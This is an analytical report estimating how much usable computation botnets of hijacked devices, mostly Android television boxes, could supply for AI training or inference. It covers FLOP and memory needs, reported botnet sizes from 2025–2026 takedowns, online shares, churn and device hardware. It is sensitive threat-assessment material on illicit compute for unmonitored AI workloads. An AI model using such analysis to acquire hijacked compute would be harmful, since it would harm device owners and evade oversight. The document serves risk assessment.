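# How much usable computation hijacked devices could supply for AI workloads

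## What usable computation means and what AI systems need

A botnet is a network of devices that malware has put under one operator's control. Each device, or bot, may be an office PC, a home router, a security camera or a television box, and its owner usually doesn't know it has been hijacked. Operators have mostly used botnets to send spam, flood websites with traffic and mine cryptocurrency. The largest botnets have held millions of devices at once. Some writers expect that operators will eventually use botnets to train or run AI models.

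Usable computation is the part of a botnet's combined arithmetic speed that a given AI task could use, so it depends on the task as much as on the botnet. Ten million hijacked processors may have the combined speed of a supercomputer on paper, but a supercomputer is also useful for AI because its chips have large, very fast memory, exchange data over short, quick links, and stay on. A hijacked camera has a weak processor, little memory and a household internet connection, and it drops out when somebody unplugs it.

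### Counting operations

The basic unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A processor's speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations it does per second. AI chips are so fast that researchers often count in whole chips instead, usually Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip. *Chip Specifications*, a table from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, lists the H100 at 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process. One H100-equivalent is therefore about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision.

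Many of the public counts of AI hardware come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, which compares chips by their 8-bit speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that choosing 8-bit speed rarely changes the ratio between two AI chips, because halving the bits usually doubles the speed. It also notes that these are paper specifications and that real performance can differ. Both points need more care with hijacked devices, because many older consumer processors gain little from 8-bit arithmetic, and a device in a thin plastic case may overheat too quickly to sustain its rated speed.

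### What training needs

A language model consists of parameters, also known as weights: billions of numbers that together determine its output. Training adjusts them on a large body of text, cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The amount of arithmetic follows a simple rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how the parameter should change takes about four more. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) applies this rule to INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that volunteers' machines trained on a trillion tokens, and gets 6 × 10^22 FLOP. One H100 would need almost two years to do that much computation at its full rated speed, which no chip sustains.

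Training software feeds thousands of tokens through the model together, so the processor can use each parameter many times after fetching it from memory. Arithmetic speed therefore usually limits training speed within a single well-built machine.

Memory is the other constraint. A standard training set-up with Adam, a common optimizer (the procedure that sets how far to move each parameter), needs about 16 bytes per parameter. Two bytes hold the parameter in 16-bit form, two hold its gradient (the correction calculated from the latest data), four hold a more precise 32-bit copy of the parameter, and eight hold two running averages that Adam uses to steady the corrections. Training a model of 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, therefore takes at least 112 GB before counting intermediate results, which is more than the 80 GB on an H100.

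Several machines can share the load, but they then have to exchange data. In the simplest arrangement, data parallelism, every machine holds a full copy of the model, processes its own share of the text and exchanges gradients with the others after each batch. SemiAnalysis lists the link between one H100 and its neighbours in a server at 450 GB per second. Epoch AI puts the typical upload speed of a home connection at around 60 megabits per second, which is about 60,000 times slower.

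Epoch AI estimated that exchanging gradients once over such a connection would take about eight days for DeepSeek V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. The original training run made about 235,000 updates, so at that rate communication alone would take about 5,000 years. Researchers have found training methods that communicate far less, but total FLOP/s is a poor measure of a botnet's capacity for training because it leaves out communication time.

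### What running a model needs

Inference, the running of a finished model, takes less computation and memory than training. It requires about two operations per parameter for each token, and the machine doesn't have to store gradients or running averages. Each parameter takes up two bytes at 16-bit precision. Compressing the parameters to 4 bits reduces this to half a byte each but somewhat lowers the model's quality. The model also needs some working memory for the text in progress, which the figures below leave out.

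| Parameters | Inference, half a byte each | Inference, two bytes each | Training, 16 bytes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.5 GB | 2 GB | 16 GB |
| 7 billion | 3.5 GB | 14 GB | 112 GB |
| 70 billion | 35 GB | 140 GB | 1,120 GB |
| 671 billion (DeepSeek V3) | 336 GB | 1,342 GB | 10,736 GB |

The usual bottleneck in inference is memory bandwidth, the speed at which a processor can read its own memory. A model produces its output one token at a time, and the processor has to read all the parameters again for each token. *Memory-Bound Inference*, a set of study notes, calculates the resulting limit for a 7-billion-parameter model on an H100. Each token requires reading 14 GB, which takes 4.2 milliseconds at 3.35 terabytes per second, so the chip can produce at most 238 tokens a second for one user. At that rate, the arithmetic uses about 0.3% of the chip's 16-bit speed.

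Weak devices compare better with an H100 on memory bandwidth than on FLOP/s. An ordinary desktop processor may have a thousandth of an H100's arithmetic speed but a sixtieth of its memory bandwidth. If the model fits in memory, the desktop can answer one person at a tolerable speed. The H100 regains most of its lead when it serves many people at once, because each pass through the parameters can then produce a token for each of them.

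FLOP/s is a loose measure of inference capacity, even inside data centres. Epoch AI has built an inference index that also accounts for memory and the links between chips, according to its *AI chips*. Li used this index in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* to estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its computing speed grew 2.6-fold.

Many large models have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the parameters for any one token. DeepSeek V3, for example, uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion. Both rules for arithmetic count only these active parameters, but the memory rules count all of them, because the next token may need a different set. The design reduces the arithmetic needed, but a botnet of small devices is at least as likely to be short of memory as of computing power.

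### Yardsticks for late 2026

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the world had AI chips equivalent to 15.7 million H100s, and that the largest single site had the equivalent of about 300,000. Both estimates are now badly out of date.

The largest data centre is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis. Epoch AI now estimates it at 1.475 million H100-equivalents, almost five times the figure a year ago. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) put it at only 1.112 million in August 2026. OpenAI's Stargate Abilene is second, with 1.019 million. Epoch AI estimates that the record has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, so any comparison with the largest data centre needs a date.

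Epoch AI estimates these figures from outside, using satellite images, permits and company filings. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) reports that about 80% of Epoch AI's power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It adds that a site may run many jobs at once, so its size is an upper limit on what one training run there could use.

The world total at the end of 2026 has to be extrapolated. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* counts about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, triple the number a year earlier, so about 11 million were added during 2025. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the capacity added each year has been growing about 2.5-fold annually. If that growth held through 2026, the year will have added about 27 million H100-equivalents, bringing the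 total to a little above 40 million.

A cruder estimate gives a similar result. The 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks have 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing, and the five biggest get about 1.1 H100-equivalents from each kilowatt. At that rate, all the tracked sites would have about 17 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the tracked sites' share of world AI compute at 44% in September, which implies a world total of about 39 million. This is more likely too high than too low, because the smaller sites may have older chips and Epoch AI's coverage has grown since September. Forty million is a fair working figure, give or take perhaps ten million.

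The compute used in training runs is harder to estimate because companies mostly don't disclose it. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) urges them to publish the compute behind each model. The largest run in Epoch AI's public summary is Grok 4, a 2025 model trained with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year, and on that trend the largest runs of late 2026 would use near 5 × 10^27 FLOP. Colossus 2 could perform almost 4 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days at 30% of its rated speed, so hardware for runs near that scale exists.

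GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, is a less demanding target. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest data center of December 2025 could complete more than 20 such runs a month. A botnet that managed to train a model on GPT-4's scale would have done about as much computation as that data center could do in a day and a half.

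OpenAI's fleet is the closest available benchmark for inference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the company was using 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, within a range of 1.25 to 2.2 million. About half of its compute that year went to serving around a billion users, or very roughly one H100-equivalent per thousand users. This is an average, and both the amount each person uses and the model that answers vary widely. Still, inference is useful at a much smaller scale than training. At OpenAI's ratio, a thousand H100-equivalents, a tiny fraction of Colossus 2, would serve about a million people.

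This report uses DeepSeek V3 as its reference model for memory needs. According to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM*, eight linked H100s have a combined 640 GB of memory, which is enough for the model at half a byte per parameter but slightly too little at one byte. Training it under the 16-byte rule would fill the memory of 134 H100s. These figures are cautious because larger open-weight models have been released since DeepSeek V3 came out in December 2024.

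To match the rated speed of Colossus 2, ten million hijacked devices would each have to supply about 150 trillion FLOP/s. That is about the rated speed of an expensive gaming graphics card, and far more than a router or camera can supply.

### From devices counted to computation used

Getting from a headline count of bots to usable computation takes a chain of reductions:

usable FLOP/s = devices counted × share online together × share with a suitable processor and enough memory × peak speed of those devices × share of peak achieved × share left after communication losses

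A bot count often includes every device that investigators saw over weeks or months, but a computation can use only the devices that are switched on at the same time. Many of those lack a processor fast enough for the work, or have too little memory to hold their part of the model. The rest will run below their rated speed. Engineers call the share of rated speed that a device achieves its utilization, and Epoch AI assumes 30% for a modern data centre. Devices that work together also spend part of their time waiting for data from one another.

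An example with invented numbers shows how far usable computation can fall below a botnet's nominal total. Suppose a botnet has ten million devices, and each is counted at 10 trillion FLOP/s, as if all were decent gaming PCs. The total is 10^20 FLOP/s, or 100,000 H100-equivalents. If 30% of the devices are online at the same time, and 5% of those have the processor and memory for the job, 150,000 devices remain, with 1,500 H100-equivalents between them. If half of that is lost to waiting, the botnet supplies 750 H100-equivalents, about one two-thousandth of Colossus 2.

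That comparison leaves out utilization because H100-equivalents measure peak speed, and data centres also run below their peak. If the botnet and the data centre both run at 30% of peak, the ratio between them stays the same. Reducing only the botnet's figure to 30% would understate its relative capacity. A household device will probably achieve less than 30%, and only that extra shortfall should count against it.

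The shares also depend on one another. People may switch off the PCs with the best graphics cards at night, while routers stay on all day but can contribute almost no computation. An average online rate for the whole botnet would then overstate how many useful machines are available, so each share has to be calculated only among the devices that passed the previous step. The amount of usable computation also depends on the task. Devices that can each hold a whole small model and answer questions on their own need to send very little data, since a page of text is only a few kilobytes. If the same devices try to train one large model together, most of them fail the memory test and the rest spend much of their time uploading data.

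## How many devices botnets hold and how long they keep them

The largest botnets that investigators reported in 2025 and 2026 had between one million and 17 million devices. Most of the devices they identified were cheap household products, especially television boxes. Some investigators add up infections over long periods and count internet addresses, which change often, so an operator can use far fewer devices at any one time than the reported totals.

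The clearest measurement of how far address counts overstate a botnet's size is from 2009, when researchers took control of the Torpig botnet for ten days. About 1.25 million IP addresses contacted their server, but they came from only about 183,000 infected machines, of which about 49,000 were online in a typical hour.

### The largest botnets

The highest count comes from the Netherlands' National Cyber Security Centre, which announced that it and the police had taken down a network of at least 17 million infected devices, run from 200 servers in the country (NCSC, 2026). NL Times' *NCSC and Dutch police disrupt global botnet controlled via Netherlands-based servers* (2026) calls it the Asocks botnet. The network included computers, routers, tablets, smartphones and other internet-connected products such as security cameras, known as Internet of Things (IoT) devices. Converting the total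 into FLOP/s would require knowing how many of each type there were.

BADBOX 2.0 is the largest botnet made up mainly of one family of products, and a case study by Claremont Graduate University (2025) describes it as the largest known botnet of internet-connected televisions. Google, which sued its operators in July 2025, put it at over 10 million uncertified Android devices, which run the free version of Android without Google's security protections. Many had malware on them before they were sold. The security firm HUMAN, which helped uncover the botnet, had found more than one million affected devices, according to PC Gamer. Both figures are minimums, so both can be true, but Google's is ten times HUMAN's.

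Kimwolf, another network of Android television boxes, grew quickly in late 2025. SecurityWeek's *Kimwolf Android Botnet Grows Through Residential Proxy Networks* reports that Synthient, a startup that tracks companies renting out household internet connections, counted over two million devices. Kimwolf's operators also ran Aisuru, whose size is less certain. Pipeline reported that the network operator Arelion put Aisuru at more than 500,000 devices, while Akamai, which helped disrupt both botnets, estimated one to four million for the two together. Aisuru also has a wider mix of devices. Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet* (2025) lists routers, firewalls, cameras and virtual machines in public clouds. The virtual machines may have much better processors than television boxes.

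In March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities acted against four botnets: Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* reports more than three million infected devices across the four, such as video recorders, webcams and Wi-Fi routers, with hundreds of thousands of them in the United States. If Synthient's count of Kimwolf is right, though, well over half of the three million were probably television boxes.

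Two more television-box networks came to light later in the year. Krebs on Security's *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet* (2026) describes Popa, a network of at least two million devices. The FBI seized its web domains in July. In November, Google and its partners dismantled XCPE, a network of more than 1.3 million boxes that left the factory with malware on them. Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) says the action would probably cut off more than 10 million other devices. Those shouldn't count towards XCPE's size, because they belong to the networks of its criminal customers, who also reached devices by other routes.

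A still larger number comes from Qrator Labs, which defends websites against floods of traffic. Its *Q1 2026 DDoS, bad bots, and BGP incidents statistics and overview* (2026) reports a botnet of 13.5 million devices, up from 1.33 million a year earlier. These are internet addresses that the company blocked during a wave of attacks, according to the body of the report.

Older botnets were as large but consisted of personal computers. Estimates for Conficker, a Windows botnet that spread from late 2008, ranged from one to ten million machines, and most of these estimates came from counting IP addresses. ITPro's *DNS Changer botnet smashed in major cyber crime bust* puts a network that the FBI took down in 2011 at more than four million computers. iTnews' *Police, security vendors take down Andromeda botnet* reports that about two million IP addresses of infected machines were identified within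 48 hours of Andromeda's 2017 takedown.

Sality, a Windows botnet from that era, had been active since at least 2003 when authorities disrupted it at the end of August 2026. By then only a little over 15,000 computers were still connected to it, according to *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* (Martin, 2026). One old botnet is not enough to show that large PC botnets have disappeared, and the Dutch network included an unknown number of computers. But every recent botnet with both a count in the millions and a clear description of its devices consists mainly of household electronics.

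| Botnet | Date | Main devices | Count | What the number covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asocks | May 2026 | Computers, phones, routers, cameras | At least 17 million | Infected devices | NCSC |
| Qrator's largest | Early 2026 | Unknown | 13.5 million | Addresses blocked in a wave of attacks | Qrator Labs |
| BADBOX 2.0 | July 2025 | Uncertified Android devices | Over 10 million | Infected devices | Google |
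| Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad | March 2026 | Television boxes, recorders, cameras, routers | Over 3 million | Infected devices, four botnets together | U.S. Justice Department |
| Popa | July 2026 | Smart televisions and streaming boxes | At least 2 million | Compromised devices | Krebs on Security |
| XCPE | November 2026 | Television boxes | Over 1.3 million | Infected devices | Krebs on Security |
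| Sality | August 2026 | Windows computers | Over 15,000 | Machines still connected | Martin |

### Why addresses are a poor count of devices

Investigators often count IP addresses because every connection reveals one. But internet providers regularly give customers new addresses, so one device can appear many times in a long count. The Torpig botnet is a good test of the size of this error because it gave each infected computer an identifier based on its hard disk, so researchers could count machines and addresses separately.

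Over ten days, the 182,800 infected machines observed used 1,247,642 IP addresses, or almost seven per machine. One computer used 694. The average was about three addresses per machine in the United States and more than thirteen in Germany. Counting addresses alone would have suggested that Italy and Germany had the most infections, but the United States had the most.

Address counts can also understate the number of devices, because all the devices in a home or office usually share one address. The Torpig researchers found a group of 9,336 infected machines behind 2,753 addresses. In one week, computers infected by Citadel, a Windows botnet that Microsoft and the FBI disrupted in 2013, contacted Microsoft's server from nearly 1.3 million addresses. When Microsoft used further details to tell apart the computers behind each address, it counted more than 1.9 million.

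An address count can overstate the number of devices more as the counting period gets longer, because more machines have time to change address. Torpig's machine and address counts differed by only 1.3% within a single hour, but by 36.5% over a day. An address count from a short period is therefore a fair estimate of the devices online, while one from a week or a year may be several times too high.

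Changing addresses may also have inflated Qrator's figure of 13.5 million. Dividing it by Torpig's ten-day ratio would give about two million devices, but this is only an illustration, because the two counts covered different countries and providers and probably different lengths of time. In an earlier measurement from the same series, Qrator Labs blocked 5.76 million addresses during an attack on a government organization on September 1, 2025. Changing addresses probably inflated that figure less because it came from a single attack.

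Even so, 5.76 million is almost twice the Justice Department's total for four botnets. Rented connections may account for part of the difference. Many hijacked television boxes serve as residential proxies, through which paying customers can send traffic. An attacker who rents these connections can make millions of household addresses appear in an attack but cannot run software on any of the devices, so those addresses add no computing capacity.

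Counting addresses can greatly overstate a botnet's size. Machines infected with Sality used more than 11 million different addresses over two decades, according to Europol figures in Infosecurity Magazine's *International Operation Disrupts Sality P2P Botnet*. CyberScoop reported this as more than 11 million infected devices. Europol put the botnet's peak at over one million machines. About 15,000 remained in 2026, according to *Peer Pressure* by CrowdStrike, the security firm that led the technical work. The 11 million figure is more than 700 times that number.

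### How many infected devices are online together

Torpig's machines reported to their server every 20 minutes while they were on, so the researchers could count how many were active each hour. The median was 49,272, or 27% of the machines they saw over the ten days. At the busiest times the count rose above 70,000, or about 38%.

The number of machines online peaked at 9 a.m. Pacific time, when people in both the United States and Europe had their computers on, and was lowest at 9 p.m. An operator who needed a fixed number of machines around the clock would have had to plan for the low point.

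Raptor Train, a more recent botnet, had a similar ratio of active devices to total devices. It consisted of small-office routers, video recorders, storage servers and cameras, and Lumen, a telecommunications company that studied it, thinks Chinese state hackers ran it. It hijacked more than 200,000 devices in all, but just over 60,000 were active at its peak in June 2023. That is about 30%, though the comparison is loose because the total covers a much longer period than Torpig's ten days.

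Television boxes may be online for more of the day than either. Many owners leave them plugged in all day, and Krebs on Security describes the devices in Popa as always-on. But XLab, a research team at the Chinese security company Qianxin, reports in *Kimwolf Exposed* that some owners switch their boxes off at night or while they are away. Kimwolf had devices in 222 countries and regions, with the most in Brazil, India and the United States. Because its devices are spread across so many time zones, the total online should vary less over the day than Torpig's did, even if individual boxes are on for no longer.

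### What observers miss and what they count twice

The Torpig researchers were unusual in that every infected machine reported to them. Most investigators see only part of a botnet. In early December 2025, for example, XLab took over one of several internet domains that Kimwolf's devices contacted for orders. It saw about 1.36 million IP addresses on December 3, 1.83 million on December 4 and 1.5 million on December 5. Many appeared on more than one day, so the three-day total was about 2.7 million different addresses. The total eventually passed 3.66 million.

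The peak on December 4 occurred because someone other than XLab had shut down some of Kimwolf's other domains, and devices that could no longer reach them tried XLab's instead. The sudden rise came from XLab seeing more of the botnet, and probably had little to do with new infections.

XLab concluded that Kimwolf had more than 1.8 million devices, but this depends on an overcount and an undercount roughly cancelling out. If Kimwolf's boxes changed address as often as Torpig's computers did, the 1.83 million addresses on the peak day belonged to only about 1.2 million boxes. But XLab couldn't see devices that were switched off or still reaching other domains. Synthient also estimated about two million, which makes XLab's figure more believable, though I would still trust it only to within a factor of two.

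Adding botnet counts together can count the same device more than once, because one device can belong to several botnets. XLab found that Aisuru and Kimwolf coexisted on the same devices between September and November 2025. Krebs on Security reported that Kimwolf's operators shared a screenshot suggesting they had broken into the control panel of BADBOX 2.0, so those two counts may overlap as well. NetNut, the proxy company behind Popa, also had its software on XCPE's boxes. The counts for all the recent television-box botnets would add up to well over 10 million, but nobody knows how many different boxes that represents.

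### How long a device stays

Devices also leave botnets for good, and new ones replace them. This churn matters more for long calculations than for traffic floods, which usually last minutes.

Torpig's records allow a rough estimate of how long a computer stayed infected. About 49,300 of the 182,800 machines were new infections during the ten days, so about 133,500 had been infected earlier. If the botnet lost machines as fast as it gained them, it replaced about 4,900 a day, and the average infection lasted about 27 days. If the botnet was growing, infections lasted longer.

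Malware is easier to remove from many IoT devices. Mirai, a 2016 program whose published code many later botnets reuse, stays only in a device's working memory, so restarting the device removes it. But the device still has the weakness that Mirai exploited and may soon join the same botnet or a different one. A count over several months can therefore include devices that one operator held for only a few days.

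Factory-installed malware lasts much longer. Restarting an XCPE or BADBOX 2.0 television box doesn't remove the malware, and few people would think to replace a box that works. These botnets probably have the most stable membership among large botnets. But their operators often sell access to several customers at once, as XCPE's operators did, so a box that stays infected for years may be running other customers' software the whole time.

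### What happens after a takedown

Operators can also lose most of a botnet in a day. Authorities and security companies usually seize or block the servers that send commands to the devices. The malware stays on the devices, but the operator can no longer reach them. Whether the operator regains control depends on how quickly the devices can find a new server.

Kimwolf recovered quickly at first. Within two days of the December 4 shutdown, XLab captured a new version with six new control domains. After another shutdown on December 10, the operators had changed their system again by December 12. The number of devices contacting XLab's domain fell to about 200,000 a day, but this count excludes the rest of the botnet, which the operators had moved to servers that XLab couldn't see.

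Kimwolf began a lasting decline in January 2026, when Synthient published its research on how the botnet had spread. Dozens of proxy companies then fixed the weakness it depended on, and the botnet broke into much smaller pieces, according to Krebs on Security. The government operation against Kimwolf, Aisuru and the two smaller botnets came in March.

Evidence on the effect of the March operation is mixed. The largest botnet that Qrator observed fell from 13.5 million addresses to 2.09 million in the following quarter, and Qrator Labs' *Q2 2026 DDoS, bad bots, and BGP incidents* (2026) names the operation as one possible reason. But in the same quarter Qrator dealt with 12 attacks of more than one terabit per second, twice as many as in all of 2025. Cloudflare recorded a fall in attacks of that size from 805 to 251, but only between the second and third quarters, months after the operation.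 Cloudflare also reports that new IoT botnets keep appearing.

Attack figures indicate the number of devices only indirectly, because a few well-connected machines can send more traffic than many slow ones. But they suggest that takedowns hurt individual operators more than they reduce the supply of vulnerable devices. An operator who planned to compute on a botnet for months would face a real risk of losing most of it halfway through, even if someone else soon built another of the same size.

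### How many devices one operator could use at once

The most direct evidence of a recent botnet's size comes from November 23, 2025, when a cloud company saw an attack from 450,000 addresses. XLab confirmed that Kimwolf was involved. Large attacks are usually short, so the number of addresses should be close to the number of devices. The 450,000 addresses are about a quarter of those XLab saw on Kimwolf's busiest day, but the operators may have held some devices back, and Aisuru may have supplied some of the addresses.

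For the largest botnets, the number of devices online at once can only be estimated roughly. If 27% of BADBOX 2.0's 10 million devices were online at once, as with Torpig, its operators could have used 2.7 million at a time. If television boxes stay on much more than office computers did in 2009, and 80% were online, the number would be 8 million. With HUMAN's minimum of one million devices, the same percentages give 270,000 to 800,000. The size of the botnet therefore adds more uncertainty to the estimate than the share online does.

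The very largest botnets could plausibly have a few million devices online at once, and there is good evidence for several hundred thousand in Kimwolf. None of these observations show how long the same devices stay online without a break. Torpig's hourly total was fairly steady from day to day, but the machines counted could have been different each time. Such turnover matters little if each device has a short, separate task. When devices work together on one calculation, each device that leaves can interrupt the rest, and its replacement must first download whatever data the missing device held.

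## Processors, memory and connections in captured devices

A botnet's computing power depends much more on the kinds of devices in it than on their number. Android television boxes are the main devices in several of the largest recent botnets, but a typical box's main processor can do only about 48 billion operations a second, roughly a twenty-thousandth of what an H100 can do. Ten million boxes together have the rated speed of fewer than 500 H100s. About 7,800 gaming PCs with Nvidia's RTX 5070, the most common graphics card among PC gamers, would match them.

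### Hardware by device class

Graphics card makers publish peak speeds. For most other processors, peak speed is the number of cores multiplied by the clock speed and by the operations each core can do per cycle. The table uses 16-bit speeds for phones and graphics cards, and 32-bit speeds for routers, television boxes and ordinary PCs, whose processors gain little or nothing from 16-bit arithmetic.

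| Device class | Example | Peak FLOP/s | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Devices needed to equal one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older router | MediaTek MT7621, two cores at 880 MHz | Under 0.1 billion | 128–512 MB | 2.4 GB/s | Over 10 million |
| Android television box | Rockchip RK3328, four cores at 1.5 GHz | 48 billion | 1–4 GB | 5–8 GB/s | 20,600 |
| Phone | Mid-range to flagship Qualcomm Snapdragon | Roughly 0.5–6 trillion | 4–16 GB | 17–77 GB/s | 165–2,000 |
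| Ordinary PC | Intel Core i5-11400, six cores | 0.8 trillion | 8–16 GB | 50 GB/s | 1,200 |
| Gaming PC, common older card | Nvidia RTX 4060 | 30 trillion | 8 GB | 272 GB/s | 33 |
| Gaming PC, common newer card | Nvidia RTX 5070 | 62 trillion | 12 GB | 672 GB/s | 16 |
| Gaming PC, expensive card | Nvidia RTX 4090 | 165 trillion | 24 GB | 1,008 GB/s | 6 |
| Small GPU server | One Nvidia T4 | 65 trillion | 16 GB | 320 GB/s | 15 |
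| Large AI server | Eight Nvidia H100s | 7,900 trillion | 640 GB | 26,800 GB/s | An eighth of one |

Advertised speeds for graphics cards can mislead. Nvidia advertises 988 trillion AI operations a second for the RTX 5070, nearly the same as the H100's 989 trillion. But the RTX 5070's figure counts 4-bit operations and assumes the chip can skip half the numbers in the calculation because they are zeros. The card's peak is about 62 trillion with 16-bit numbers, no skipping and sums kept at 32 bits, as training usually requires.

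Older routers and cameras can do almost no AI work. The MT7621, a chip in many home routers, has no hardware for floating-point arithmetic, so it has to carry out each operation as a long series of integer steps. HiSilicon's Hi3518E, a chip for cheap cameras, has 64 MB of memory. A model with a billion parameters needs about eight times that, even at half a byte per parameter. Some newer routers have four cores similar to those in a television box, and some newer cameras have a small processor for recognizing people that can do about a trillion 8-bit operations a second.

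Botnets have moved towards more powerful devices over the past decade. According to XLab comments reported by The Hacker News, the giant botnets that began with Mirai in 2016 consisted mainly of routers and cameras, while several more recent ones consist of smart televisions and television boxes. A television box does arithmetic several hundred times faster than an old router, though the router's speed is almost negligible.

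XLab published some of the model names it found in Kimwolf, including the X96Q and the MX10. Sellers list the X96Q with an Allwinner H313 chip and 1 or 2 GB of memory, and the MX10 with an RK3328 chip and up to 4 GB. Both chips have four of Arm's small, low-power Cortex-A53 cores. Kimwolf also infected tablets and televisions, so some of its devices were probably faster.

Phones are far more powerful than television boxes. A flagship phone can read its memory faster than an ordinary desktop PC can. But a phone has no fan, and flagship models often lose a third or more of their graphics speed within 20 minutes in stress tests. Heavy computation also drains the battery within hours, so a phone could do long jobs only while charging.

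### The raw total for ten million television boxes

The peak speed of one box is:

4 cores × 1.5 × 10^9 cycles per second × 8 operations per cycle = 4.8 × 10^10 FLOP/s

A Cortex-A53 core can perform eight operations per cycle, because it processes four 32-bit numbers at once and multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations. Ten million boxes therefore peak at 4.8 × 10^17 FLOP/s. That equals about 485 H100s at 989 trillion FLOP/s each, or 61 eight-GPU servers, so it takes about 165,000 boxes to match one server. Colossus 2's rated speed is about 3,000 times that of all ten million boxes.

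This comparison depends heavily on number format. The Cortex-A53 can't calculate directly in 16 bits, so its figure is for 32-bit numbers, while the H100's is for 16-bit numbers. Nvidia rates the H100 at only 67 trillion FLOP/s for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and at that rate ten million boxes would equal about 7,200 H100s. But AI developers rarely need 32-bit precision for most of their work, so the estimate of 485 H100s is more useful.

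Different chips would change the total by about a factor of two. The Cortex-A55, the successor to the A53, can process 16-bit numbers twice as fast as 32-bit ones. The small graphics unit in a box might add 50% to the main processor's speed, if software could use it. Even with both, ten million boxes would have a combined rated speed below that of 1,500 H100s.

The same boxes compare much better with H100s on memory. At 2 GB each, they have 20 million GB of memory in total, the same as 250,000 H100s. At 5 GB per second each, their combined memory bandwidth equals that of about 15,000 H100s. But each processor can read only its own memory at that speed and has to fetch anything else over the internet, so these totals are only meaningful for jobs that fit on a single box.

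Few AI jobs fit in an Android box's memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, 2 GB is enough to train a model of 125 million parameters, about the size of the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Running a model takes less memory. A billion parameters at half a byte each take up 0.5 GB. A box could read that much ten times a second, so it could produce at most ten tokens a second. But Android and its apps also need memory, and a 1 GB box might not have 0.5 GB free.

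### How far real work falls below peak

A processor reaches its peak only if every core does a full set of multiplications and additions in every cycle, without waiting for data. The Raspberry Pi 4, a small hobbyist computer, gives an idea of how close a cheap Arm chip comes. It has four cores at 1.5 GHz, so its 32-bit peak by the same formula is 48 billion FLOP/s. Hobbyists who run Linpack, the benchmark used to rank the world's supercomputers, get about 11 billion 64-bit FLOP/s from it. That corresponds to perhaps 22 billion at 32 bits, a little under half the peak.

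Television boxes running AI models would probably do fewer calculations per second than a Raspberry Pi 4 running Linpack. The Pi has a more advanced type of core, and Linpack consists mostly of large matrix calculations, which suit processors well. A compressed model also needs extra steps to unpack its 4-bit parameters. Many boxes have poor cooling and slow down when they get hot, and someone may be watching a film on the box while the model runs.

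Meta reported that its H100s ran at 38 to 43% of peak while training Llama 3 405B, a large open-weight model. If television boxes ran at 20% of peak, about half of Meta's rate, ten million of them would supply about as much computation as 240 H100s.

When a model produces text for one user, memory bandwidth limits its speed instead. With a 7-billion-parameter model stored at half a byte per parameter, an ordinary PC that reads 50 GB a second can produce at most 14 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. The limit is about 78 for the RTX 4060, 190 for the RTX 5070 and 960 for the H100, only 67 times the PC's limit.

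Most PCs used for gaming have enough main memory for such a model. Valve (2026), which runs the games store Steam, found in January that almost 88% of its users' computers had at least 16 GB. About 95% supported AVX2, instructions that let a processor work on eight 32-bit numbers at once. Office computers are often older and have less memory, but many could still run a small model.

### How scarce suitable graphics cards are

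A graphics card makes a PC dozens of times faster at AI work, but only if the model fits in the card's memory. HardverFokusz.hu's *Az RTX 5070 lett a legnépszerűbb videókártya* (2026) reports the November results of Valve's monthly survey of its users' hardware. Of the computers surveyed, 35.01% had 8 GB of video memory, 20.81% had 12 GB, 17.07% had 16 GB and only 2.32% had 24 GB.

An 8 GB card can run a 7-billion-parameter model at half a byte per parameter, so a large share of gaming PCs could do useful inference. Training needs much more memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, a single 8 GB card can train a model of at most half a billion parameters, and a single 24 GB card can train one of at most 1.5 billion. Larger models have to be split between machines or trained with methods that need less memory.

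The survey's memory figures are unreliable from month to month. In July, Tom's Hardware reported that 16 GB had become the most common size, with 25.9% of computers against 25.32% for 8 GB. By November the 16 GB share had fallen to 17%, which is faster than gamers could have replaced their graphics cards. Judd (2026), in *Steam Hardware Survey*, thinks the latest swings look more like a sampling error or a change in how Valve detects memory than real changes in hardware.

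The July result was doubtful too. HotHardware attributed it to a quirk in the survey, because older and cheaper cards are the most common on Steam. Notebookcheck reported early in the year that Valve was fixing errors in how it measured video memory. Valve also decided to count only the graphics processor with the most memory in computers that have several. TweakTown points out that the figures also include integrated graphics, which are built into the main processor and use the PC's ordinary memory. That memory is much slower than a graphics card's.

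Valve's list of card models suggests that its January memory figures overstate the share of PCs with the most memory. The memory figures put 4.72% of computers at 24 or 32 GB, but the cards with that much memory (the RTX 3090, RTX 4090, RTX 5090 and Radeon RX 7900 XTX) added up to 2.02%. Cards too rare to have their own entry may explain some of the difference, but 2% is close to November's figure and probably more accurate.

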